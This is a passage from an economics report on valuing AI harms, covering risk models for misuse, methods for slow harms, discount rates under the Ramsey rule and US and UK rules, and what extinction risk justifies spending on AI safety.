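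*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals adopt AI tools, gives another reason to doubt the largest part of the estimate. It found "very little real disruption" of low-level cybercrime, which suggests that criminals' results improve more slowly than benchmark scores. The study appeared a month before Mythos Preview, so it cannot refute an estimate for a model of that ability.

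### Why slow harms need other methods

The four-factor formula suits misuse because analysts can count criminals' attempts, see which ones succeed, and add up the money victims lose. But when someone gradually stops checking a chatbot's answers, there is no attempt to count and no date on which the harm occurs. The loss per hour of use is also unknown. The benchmarks that Schwartz and colleagues criticize mostly score single answers, so they would miss a habit that forms slowly.

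A developer could run a randomized trial for several weeks before release, but the long-term effect would remain uncertain. Suppose that unaided test scores fall by 0.5 percent in the first four weeks. After five years, the loss would still be 0.5 percent if the decline stopped there, but 28 percent if scores kept falling by 0.5 percent every four weeks.

Participants' opinions can also change during a trial. In the biology study, people with access to AI thought it less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while those without access became more convinced that it would have helped them. A two-week trial would have missed both changes.

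Small average effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product, but they are hard to detect. A trial would need about 39,000 participants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.02 standard deviations (a fiftieth of the typical spread between people).

If the comparison group in a trial keeps using existing chatbots, the trial measures only the harm the new model adds. Ten successive models could each add almost no harm while the total became large, so some trials should include a comparison group that gives up chatbots altogether.

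Early indicators are measurements that predict a later harm. One example is how often users accept an answer without checking it. Suppose a model lowers students' unaided test scores by 4 points, and earlier studies link each point to $100 a year in later pay. The predicted loss is $400 a year for each student. This estimate assumes that AI affects pay only through the skills on the test, and that a point lost to AI reduces pay as much as a point lost for any other reason.

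The biology trial shows that an indicator can mislead. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, yet it did not complete the core tasks more often. Developers should still choose indicators before release, because the choice determines what they need to log. They can also state in advance what result would lead them to change or withdraw a feature.

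When nobody can defend a probability, analysts can publish a range of scenarios and state the assumptions behind each one. The losses of 0.5 and 28 percent, for example, differ only in whether the loss continues, so following the same participants for longer would be more useful than recruiting more participants for four weeks. However, readers may treat a middle scenario as the most likely one, even if the analyst has no evidence for it.

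Researchers can also simulate a population of artificial people who follow rules about, for example, how often they consult a chatbot and whom they trust. With such a simulation, researchers could explore whether a false claim spreads further when half the population relies on the same model, but the result would depend on the rules.

Using language models to simulate people would make the simulated behavior more varied, though not necessarily more accurate. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts did. A simulated population with the same flaw would contain too few unusually isolated or trusting users, who may be most at risk. A simulation would deserve more weight if it first reproduced a known result that its designers had not used to build it, such as the decline in students' mental health when Facebook reached their colleges.

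Trials offer stronger evidence than the other methods because they observe real people and include a comparison group. None of these methods can yet support a dollar estimate of a slow harm before a model is released.

### Real use, adaptation and shared errors

The estimates for misuse are easier to calculate, but they also have serious weaknesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed them. One concern was that most models treat their factors as independent without good reason. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs of factors that could be related, and analysts seldom have data on those relationships.

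Tests also differ from real use. Novices may fail to get good answers from a model that scores well on benchmarks, while a determined criminal may have more time and better tools than any volunteer. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the uplift that a risk model predicts with the result of a randomized trial. This would be worth doing, but it checks only one factor. In the worked example, knowing the exact rise in the chance of success would reduce the uncertainty in the total from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6.7, which still leaves a range of $30 million to $1.3 billion.

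Companies also adapt by repairing weaknesses, and criminals adapt by changing tactics. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that companies may use AI less as it becomes more capable, if a break-in would be very costly and they cannot limit what the AI has access to. In that case, a risk model that holds companies' behavior fixed would overstate the damage and omit the benefits companies lose by using AI less.

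*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a network of linked variables that includes defenses. This is more realistic but needs far more data, because a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can require a separate probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues note that even then, a standard network cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. Their workshop participants generally favored updating estimates after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

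Averaging the answers of several experts removes only the errors they do not share. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n experts is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors of nine experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their estimates is only about as accurate as that of 1.8 independent experts. The errors of five personas played by one language model are probably even more correlated.

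Averaging experts' estimates does not correct a mistake that many of them share, such as counting every loss from an attack involving AI as harm caused by AI. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, wrote that attacks involving AI already cost the world far more than $20 billion a year. That figure would include losses that would have happened without AI.

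Analysts can publish ranges, change one assumption at a time and compare models built by separate teams. A range helps only if readers know what it leaves out. Jackson and colleagues warn that many totals may be too low because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, while Anterola and colleagues call their own estimate an upper bound because it ignores defensive AI. A single estimate can leave out both some harms and defensive AI, so it may be unclear whether it is too high or too low.

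The best way to check experts' forecasts is to score them against what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Experts who estimate AI's harms could regularly forecast things that others can soon check, such as how often the next model will complete a simulated attack or how many companies will report ransomware next year. Analysts could then give more weight to estimates from the experts with the best records.

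Scoring forecasts does not work for rare disasters. An event with a 0.3 percent chance each year happens about once in 333 years, and one with a 1.5 percent chance about once in 67, so it would take far too long to learn which forecast was better. Scoring also cannot directly test how much difference a release made, because we can observe what happens with the release or without it, but not both. Testing that difference requires a comparison after deployment, such as a staggered rollout.

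Some decisions do not require a precise estimate of total harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent 60 percent of the harm in the worked example. It is worth buying if the harm exceeds about $17 million, which is below the estimated range of $22 million to $1.8 billion. The developer would learn more from testing whether the safeguard prevents 60 percent of the harm than from refining the estimate.

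## Discounting harms that arrive years later

A developer pays for a safeguard now, but much of the harm it prevents may come years later, so comparing the two requires a discount rate. The rate hardly matters for most fraud, where victims lose their money within months, but it matters a great deal for carbon dioxide, whose harms can come much later. A $1 billion loss a year from now is worth $980 million today at 2 percent and $935 million at 7 percent. The same loss a century from now is worth $138 million at 2 percent and $1.2 million at 7 percent.

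### The Ramsey rule

Economists often derive the discount rate from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. It assumes that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Suppose an extra dollar adds c^(−η) to the wellbeing of someone with income c, where η measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If η = 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. If η = 1.5, it matters about 35 percent as much.

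Suppose also that society gives wellbeing less weight for each year of delay, at a rate δ, simply because it comes later. Let x be the most that is worth giving up today to prevent a loss of $1 in t years. The sacrifice and the loss then matter equally:

x × c₀^(−η) = cₜ^(−η)/(1 + δ)^t

If income grows at rate g, then cₜ = c₀(1 + g)^t, and

x = 1/[(1 + δ)(1 + g)^η]^t

This matches the present-value formula, 1/(1 + r)^t, if 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η. For small rates, that is very nearly

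r = δ + ηg

With δ = 1 percent, η = 1.5 and g = 2 percent, the discount rate is 4 percent. One percentage point comes from impatience (δ). The other three (ηg) reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, so losing a dollar will hurt them less. If incomes were going to fall, ηg would be negative, and a dollar lost in the future could count for more than a dollar lost today.

The term ηg applies the reasoning behind the income weights for rich and poor people to people living at different times. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend setting η to 1.25 for both purposes. Someone with half the income of another person would then get 2.4 times the weight.

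### Why the rate decides whether smokers cost others money

A higher discount rate usually makes an activity with delayed effects look less harmful, but it makes cigarettes look more harmful because their largest delayed effect is a saving. The table gives Viscusi's estimates of what a pack costs other people through insurance, pensions and taxes, excluding second-hand smoke. These estimates use a 20-year moving average of tar levels, so the total at 3 percent differs slightly from the 30-cent saving in his main estimate.

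| Cost to others per pack | 0% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care before age 65 | +$0.27 | +$0.30 | +$0.33 |
| Medical care from age 65 | +$0.33 | +$0.15 | +$0.08 |
| Group life insurance | +$0.20 | +$0.11 | +$0.08 |
| Lost taxes on earnings | +$0.72 | +$0.33 | +$0.10 |
| Sick leave and fires | +$0.02 | +$0.03 | +$0.04 |
| Nursing homes | −$0.52 | −$0.20 | −$0.07 |
| Pensions and Social Security | −$2.42 | −$1.00 | −$0.31 |
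| Net | −$1.41 | −$0.27 | +$0.25 |

Raising the discount rate from 0 to 5 percent removes 87 percent of the pension savings, which come at the end of life. Medical costs before 65, which come earlier, rise slightly. This rise suggests that the calculation discounts the packs as well as the costs.

The discount rate can determine whether smoking produces a net gain or a net loss for others. Suppose a 25-year-old smoker will cost an insurer an extra $1,000 at 55 and save a pension fund $2,000 by dying before 75. Without discounting, others gain $1,000. At 3 percent, the cost is worth $412 today and the saving $456, so others gain $44. At 5 percent, the cost is worth $231 and the saving $174, so others lose $57.

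Viscusi considers 3 percent the most reasonable discount rate because it matches the long-run return on investment in the US economy after inflation. His net figure changes sign at about 4 percent, so a modest disagreement about the rate can turn an argument for subsidizing cigarettes into one for taxing them.

### Carbon dioxide at three rates

EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives separate estimates for three discount rates. The Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists them by year of emission, in 2020 dollars per metric ton of carbon dioxide.

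| Year of emission | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point nearly triples EPA's value for a ton emitted in 2020. Muller estimates the greenhouse gas damage from US data centers in 2025 at $20.0 billion, using $190 a ton. The estimate would be $12.6 billion at $120 a ton and $35.8 billion at $340. His $190 is slightly low even at a 2 percent rate, since EPA's value for a ton emitted in 2025 is $210.

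### Market returns or near-zero impatience

The economist William Nordhaus holds that the discount rate should match what investments earn. If ordinary investments return 5.5 percent a year after inflation, a climate project that returns 2 percent leaves later generations poorer than they could have been. He therefore chose values of δ and η that reproduce market returns. A 2007 version of his climate model used δ = 1.5 percent and η = 2, which gives 5.5 percent if incomes grow by 2 percent a year.

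Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, started from ethics instead. He saw no reason to give people less weight because they are born later, and set δ at 0.1 percent only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, the discount rate is 1.4 percent. At that rate, a loss of $1 billion a century from now is worth $249 million today, compared with $4.7 million at 5.5 percent.

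Differences in η and the growth forecast account for 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. Impatience, which people often describe as the subject of the dispute, accounts for only 1.4.

Nordhaus's argument depends on someone investing the money and passing the proceeds on to the people harmed. Suppose an AI company saves $10 million by leaving out a safeguard and pays it to shareholders, who spend it on holidays. The people harmed in 30 years receive nothing, even though the money could have earned a return. The argument also fails for losses that money cannot compensate for.

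Stern's values also have an awkward implication. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that, in a simple economy where investment earns 4 percent and technology does not improve, they would require people to save 97.5 percent of their income. If η is 2, the required saving falls to about half of their income. Dasgupta's objection therefore supports a higher η more than it supports impatience. A higher η gives more weight to the present generation because it is poorer than later ones.

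The gap between welfare-based and market-based discount rates has narrowed in Britain. Freeman and Groom estimate a risk-free rate of 1.875 percent from a version of the Ramsey rule, while inflation-protected UK government bonds yield slightly over 2 percent. They find a wider gap for risky projects, where market evidence suggests adding about 1.9 points and welfare models about 0.5. Shares earn about five points more than safe bonds, so "the market rate" varies widely depending on the asset. *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, from the research center CETEx, recommends keeping a welfare-based rate. Freeman and Groom agree in principle but use market returns as a check.

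### Rates that fall over time

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. Suppose 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be correct. A loss of $1 billion in a century is worth $370 million today at 1 percent and $7.6 million at 5 percent. The average, $189 million, is what a single rate of 1.7 percent would give. For a loss ten years away, the equivalent rate is 2.8 percent. The equivalent rate falls toward 1 percent at long horizons because the value calculated at 5 percent adds almost nothing to the average.

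Christian Gollier, another economist, noticed that the same uncertainty seems to support the opposite conclusion. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1 percent and $131.50 at 5 percent. The average is $67, equivalent to a rate of 4.3 percent, and this rate rises as the horizon lengthens. In a 2010 paper, Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in favor of rates that fall as the horizon lengthens. The calculation has to account for how much a dollar matters in each case, and it matters most when growth and returns have been poor.

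A falling discount rate is therefore justified only if uncertainty about growth persists. If a bad decade is usually followed by a good one, income a century from now is fairly predictable. Freeman and Groom examined UK consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline in the rate. Only the possibility of a long period of slower or faster growth justified a larger decline, of 0.75 percentage points over about a century. AI may widen that uncertainty considerably, since there is no long record of growth in an economy where machines do much of the research.

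### Discounting money but not wellbeing

The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that governments should not discount future wellbeing at all. In their view, distance in time matters no more than distance in space. With δ at only 1 percent, one death today would count for as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. Ramsey similarly called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" in the paper that introduced the rule.

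Parfit and Cowen's argument does not rule out discounting money. A later generation may be richer, a forecast harm may never happen, and money set aside now can earn a return. But each of these reasons applies only to some harms, so Parfit and Cowen would consider each one directly instead of combining them into one annual discount rate. For example, if a harm has a 40 percent chance of never occurring, an analyst should multiply the size of the harm by 0.6. Raising the discount rate would instead shrink the harm more the later it arrives, whether or not the uncertainty grows with time.

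Defenders of a positive δ reply that parents care more about their own children than about strangers' descendants, and that a democratic government should respect what its citizens want. This explains why people may spend more on their own families, but it is a much less convincing reason for a company to discount the harm it does to strangers because they are young or unborn.

Health raises a related difficulty because nobody can save a year of good health for later. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, one consultant suggests that many people would accept slightly worse health today for better health in old age. Such a preference would count against assuming that everyone wants health benefits sooner.

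### What the US and UK governments use

US agencies currently follow 2003 rules, known as Circular A-4, which call for estimates at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate reflects the return savers receive, and the higher one reflects the pre-tax return on private capital. A 2023 revision replaced both with a starting rate of 2 percent that fell to 1.1 percent for effects in the distant future. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office withdrew that revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Two months later, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, likewise restored the 1992 rules on federal programs, which use 7 percent as their standard rate.

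The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that COBRA, the model Han and colleagues used for data centers, still had a default discount rate of 2 percent nearly ten months after the president ordered the return to the old rules. EPA told staff to enter the new rates by hand.

The UK kept a rate of 3.5 percent for more than 20 years. It consisted of 0.5 percent for impatience, 2 percent for growth (with η = 1) and 1 percent for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom recommended cutting expected growth to 1.5 percent and raising η to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5 points because the possibility of a severe economic collapse makes safe savings more valuable:

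0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

They rounded this to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields and other countries' rules, then added 1 point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. The government adopted the resulting 3 percent in its 2026 Budget and promised a review every five years. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

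The table shows what $1 billion of future harm is worth today under these rules and recommendations.

| Rule | Rate | Harm in 30 years | Harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, lower rate | 3% | $412 million | $52 million |
| US, higher rate | 7% | $131 million | $1.2 million |
| UK, before the 2026 change | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | $356 million | $51 million |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | $412 million | $78 million |
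| Freeman and Groom, protection against disasters | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | $640 million | $339 million |

At a 7 percent discount rate, a US agency could reject a rule that costs $2 million today and would prevent $1 billion of harm in a century. That rate is hard to defend for harms to the public, because it includes a reward for taking business risk and assumes that the money spent on prevention would otherwise stay invested for 100 years.

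### If AI makes the economy grow much faster

Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth lowers the present value of future harm. The next table uses δ = 1 percent and η = 1.5 for a harm that comes in 30 years and would cost $1 billion at today's incomes.

| | Growth of 2% | Growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 4% | 16% |
| Present value if the loss stays at $1 billion | $308 million | $12 million |
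| Present value if the loss rises with income | $558 million | $203 million |

At 10 percent growth, average income would be 17 times as high in 30 years, so a fixed loss of $1 billion would matter little. But people pay more to protect their health as they get richer. If the loss grows in proportion to income, it also becomes 17 times as large, and its present value at 10 percent growth is $203 million, compared with $12 million for the fixed loss.

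More generally, if the value of a loss rises by ε percent for each 1 percent rise in income, the effective rate is roughly

δ + (η − ε)g

When ε equals η, growth does not affect the discount rate, which then reflects only impatience. When ε is larger than η, faster growth makes a future harm count for more. ε could exceed η for something that AI cannot reproduce, such as privacy or the company of other people, if it becomes scarce while everything else becomes cheap.

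The UK has treated health in nearly this way, with a separate discount rate of 1.5 percent. Freeman and Groom would instead let the money value of health rise with income and then apply the ordinary rate. If values rise by 2 percent a year, discounting them at the old 3.5 percent rate gives almost the same result as discounting constant values at 1.5 percent. Their method is better for AI because readers can see the assumption about rising values. Readers can also more easily notice when an analyst uses one growth forecast for the losses and another for the discount rate, an inconsistency Freeman and Groom found in some UK departments.

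When growth is uncertain, analysts should average present values rather than growth rates. If growth rates of 2 and 10 percent are equally likely, the fixed loss has an average present value of $160 million. An analyst who used the average growth rate of 6 percent would discount at 10 percent and get only $57 million.

The Ramsey rule also assumes that the decision is too small to change the growth rate. That is usually reasonable for one release among many. A government deciding whether to slow all frontier AI would be changing the growth rate, so it could not take 10 percent as given. For projects of that kind, Freeman and Groom recommend comparing people's wellbeing directly, year by year, with and without the project.

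### When the people harmed do not get richer

Average income growth is the wrong input to the discount rate if the growth goes to people other than those harmed. Suppose nine of ten people earn $50,000 throughout, while the tenth person's income rises from $50,000 to $1 million. Average income nearly triples, but a dollar matters as much as before to the other nine. If AI harms those nine, the growth rate g for that harm is zero.

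With δ at 1 percent and no growth in the victims' incomes, $1 billion of harm in 30 years has a present value of $742 million, even if the economy grows by 10 percent a year. If their incomes fall by 1 percent a year, the discount rate becomes −0.5 percent and the present value rises to $1.16 billion.

The victims may also start out poorer than average. If their income is half of today's average and never grows, weighting their loss with η = 1.5 multiplies the $742 million by 2.8, giving about $2.1 billion.

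Average growth would be closer to the right input if a government taxed the winners and shared the proceeds. An analyst should count such payments only where a law provides for them, because the possibility of compensation does not make anyone richer. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to consider whether its income weights should refer to average or median consumption. That choice would matter much more if the gains from AI went mainly to its owners.

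### Harms that are worst in bad times

Suppose everyone's income in 30 years is equally likely to be double or half what it is today. One harm would cost $2 billion only if incomes double, and another would cost $2 billion only if they halve. Each has an expected cost of $1 billion. But with η = 1.5, before any discount for impatience, the first counts as $354 million and the second as $2.83 billion, eight times as much.

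This is why Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 1.5 percent, half the usual rate, for projects, such as pandemic preparedness, whose benefits come mainly in a disaster. Some protections against AI's harms fit this description. In the model in *Cognitive Debt*, people's unaided skills are most valuable when AI fails, and a widespread failure could itself cause a recession. Having nurses or engineers practice without AI would then work like insurance. So would defending hospitals against cyberattacks during a war.

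Local air pollution from data centers would be greatest if AI succeeded commercially and demand for computing boomed. Many of the people affected might then be better off, so a somewhat higher discount rate would probably be reasonable for this harm, provided the people downwind share in the boom.

The adjustment needs evidence about when a harm will occur. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to approve each exception, because the sponsor of almost any project could describe it as protection against disaster.

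### What evidence can settle

Some disagreements about the discount rate are about facts, while others would remain if everyone agreed on every forecast.

| Input | What evidence can help settle | What remains an ethical choice |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience, δ | How people weigh present against later wellbeing | Whether later people should count for less |
| Value of extra income, η | How people trade income against risk | How much more a dollar should count for a poorer person |
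| Growth, g | Likely incomes of the people harmed | Whether to count everyone or only one country's residents |
| Timing of the harm | Whether it comes in good times or bad | How much priority to give people in bad times |
| Size of the loss | How willingness to pay changes with income | Whether to value a richer generation's health more highly |

Evidence about behavior alone cannot settle even the values of δ and η. A survey might find that most people discount their grandchildren's wellbeing by 1 percent a year, and a reader could accept that finding and still think those people are wrong to do so.

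The values Freeman and Groom consider plausible are an impatience rate (δ) of 0 or 0.5 percent, an η of 1 to 1.5, growth of 1 to 1.75 percent, and a deduction of up to 1 point for rare disasters. Together, these give a risk-free rate anywhere from 0 to 3.1 percent. At η = 1.25, varying growth across its range changes the rate by 0.9 points, while varying impatience changes it by 0.5. Better forecasts of who will gain from AI could therefore narrow disagreement about the rate more than settling the philosophical dispute over impatience would.

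For ordinary projects, Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to state a single discount rate for each level of risk and time horizon, and to stop testing alternative rates. A common rate keeps departments from choosing whichever one favors their own projects. AI developers have no common rule, so a developer that wanted to make a delayed harm look small could use 7 percent. Developers' accounts should therefore list the expected loss in each year before discounting, and who bears it, as Freeman and Groom recommend for projects that affect later generations. Readers could then apply a different rate.

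## Catastrophic and irreversible harms

Discounting shrinks distant harms, but even a small chance of a disaster that kills everyone can remain enormous. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 340 million Americans, the expected toll is 3.4 million deaths. At $10 million per statistical life, a round figure that many US agencies use, the expected loss is

0.01 × 340 million × $10 million = $34 trillion

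or more than the US economy produces in a year. If the disaster were 30 years away, a discount rate of 7 percent would still leave $4.5 trillion.

### How a small probability takes over

Muller estimates that all US data centers caused $24.6 billion in damage in 2025, which equals the expected loss from a 1 in 138,000 chance of extinction. Nobody can tell that probability from one ten times higher or lower. If extinction were added to the total, the uncertainty in its estimate would therefore be larger than the data center damage, the one harm that researchers have measured well.

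When the harm is extinction, tiny changes in probability greatly change the expected number of deaths. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes a fellow mathematician who left the field to work on AI safety, reasoning that if mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is right, but the result depends on the assumed 0.1 percent. If their work lowered the risk by one in a million, the figure would be about 8,000 lives.

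Developers can use the same arithmetic to count a release's benefits. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a release leads to a treatment saving 10 million Americans is worth $100 billion, and nobody can check that probability either.

### Why the value of a statistical life may not extend this far

The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about small risks, such as 1 in 100,000. A 1 percent risk is 1,000 times as large, so simple multiplication implies that each person would pay $100,000 to avoid it, more than the average yearly output per person of about $86,000. People who had already given up most of their income would pay less for the last reduction in risk than for the first.

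Suppose a person values her remaining life at v years of consumption, and an extra dollar matters a quarter as much to someone with twice the income (η = 2). The largest share of one year's consumption she would give up to remove a risk p is

pv/(1 + pv)

With v = 180 and p = 1 percent, she would pay 64 percent of a year's consumption, while multiplying v by p gives 180 percent. If she could spread the payments over ten years, she would pay about 153 percent in total. Much of the gap therefore depends on how quickly she has to pay.

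Other considerations push the value up. People who buy safer cars expect their families and country to survive them, so their choices are weak evidence of what they would pay to prevent everyone's death. The calculation also gives no weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify spending on prevention without counting those people. They warn that giving great weight to future generations would require extreme sacrifices from the present one, a policy that a democratic government could not adopt.

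The $34 trillion could therefore be too high or too low. In a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh says standard economic tools suit marginal changes and risks with known probabilities. He would still keep cost-benefit analysis, because it forces people to consider how large the loss would be.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

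In his model, people divide their income y between consumption and spending x on safety. A catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period of T years. People choose x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ)βV

where u is the wellbeing they get from consumption, δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of life afterward and β discounts it to the present. Spending lowers the probability:

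δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^m]

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the part that spending can remove, and m is total spending in years of GDP. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of the removable part.

Jones assumes in his baseline that the risk at the end of ten years is 1 percent, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in a third of them.

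These recommendations are higher than his assumptions justify. With GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person. The error arises because Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life at 180 of those ten-year units, when the 180 should be in single years. The next table compares his results with a recalculation that uses ten-year units for both.

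| Risk without spending | Other assumptions | Jones's share of GDP | Share with matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Baseline | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1% | Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| 1% | A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0 |
| 1% | A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| 1% | One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |
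| 2% | Baseline | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | Baseline | Not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | Baseline | Not given | 15.8% |

With matching units, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates should still favor very large spending, but at a risk of 1 percent, justifying the spending requires either counting future generations or believing that safety spending works better than Jones assumes.

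That second belief is reasonable, because nobody has measured ξ. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion (Gilson, 2026), and spending $310 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to Americans by at least 1 in 11,000. Jones's baseline implies a smaller reduction, about 1 in 29,000, but some safeguards could achieve far more per dollar. Evidence on particular safeguards would be more useful than another estimate of the overall risk.

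The economist Justin Wolfers brought Jones's work to a wider audience in his September 2026 essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* Wolfers (2026), in *Behind Every Number is a Person*, summarizes the case by comparing AI safety with airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives worth $50 billion. He uses Jones's figure of 1 percent of GDP as a conservative budget for AI safety. The analogy explains why people should pay to avoid a disaster that may never happen, but nobody has a count of lives saved by AI safety like the one researchers have for airbags.

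In a follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), Wolfers argues that losing trillions of dollars of AI investment would matter little compared with stakes in the quadrillions. Valued at $10 million each, American lives alone are worth $3.4 quadrillion. But the lost investment should be compared with the value of the resulting reduction in risk. At that valuation, giving up $3 trillion would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.09 percentage points.

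The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school also asked economists about AI that September, but the question was about a financial risk. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions the alarm over extinction, then turns to overvalued shares and the scale of AI investment, which Goldman Sachs expected to reach 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* likewise describes the question as whether the industry is concentrating risk. The poll therefore doesn't show what economists would spend to prevent extinction, which, unlike an investment bust, leaves no chance of recovery.

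### When the expected loss has no finite value

Jones assumes a probability and a maximum loss. Weitzman asked in 2009 what happens when analysts cannot rule out ever larger losses. Suppose a disaster costs $1 billion with probability 1/2, $2 billion with probability 1/4, $4 billion with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds half a billion dollars to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. Statisticians call such a risk fat-tailed because the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows.

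Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which society should be willing to give up almost anything to avoid the risk of extreme climate change. Scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, and Weitzman assumed that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as income approaches zero. Under these conditions, cost-benefit analysis offers no usable answer.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The expected loss is finite if the probability of an outcome falls fast enough as its severity rises, or if the loss from even the worst outcome is limited. People may also learn of the danger in time to act. He added that the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending to prevent any event with a tiny chance of ending civilization, such as an asteroid strike.

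Putting a dollar value on lives limits the possible loss. If no loss can exceed $3.4 quadrillion, the expected loss in the example is about $12 billion. Nordhaus is right that this makes the expected loss finite, but Weitzman's concern remains. If the probabilities were instead 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, the expected loss would be about $1 trillion under the same limit. We could not reliably tell the two patterns apart from a record of a few small AI incidents.

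### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that uncertainty can justify delaying an irreversible decision, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. They studied the development of wild land. An owner who preserves a valley can still build on it next year, but cannot restore it after building. Keeping the choice open therefore has its own value, which economists call option value.

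Suppose a new model has a 90 percent chance of producing $10 billion of benefits and a 10 percent chance of doing $60 billion of permanent harm. Waiting a year would cost $1 billion of the benefits, but tests during that year would show whether the model would produce the benefits or do the harm. The table gives the expected gain in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
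| Permanent harm, informative tests | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| Permanent harm, no new information | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Developer can withdraw the model after $6 billion of harm, informative tests | 8.4 | 8.1 |

Waiting is the better choice only in the first row, where it remains better as long as the tests catch more than 15 percent of harmful models. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so delay is more valuable before a downloadable release.

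Delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients whom the model would have helped. An account should include these losses among the harms of waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause for safety work to an earlier economic model by Jones. In the corrected version, which fixes a coding error, a pause is optimal in some cases. The answer also depends on η, which measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. Jones found that when η = 1, large gains in income could justify a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. When η is 2 or more, people should accept far less risk, because extra income soon adds little to their wellbeing.

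### Gradual loss of human influence

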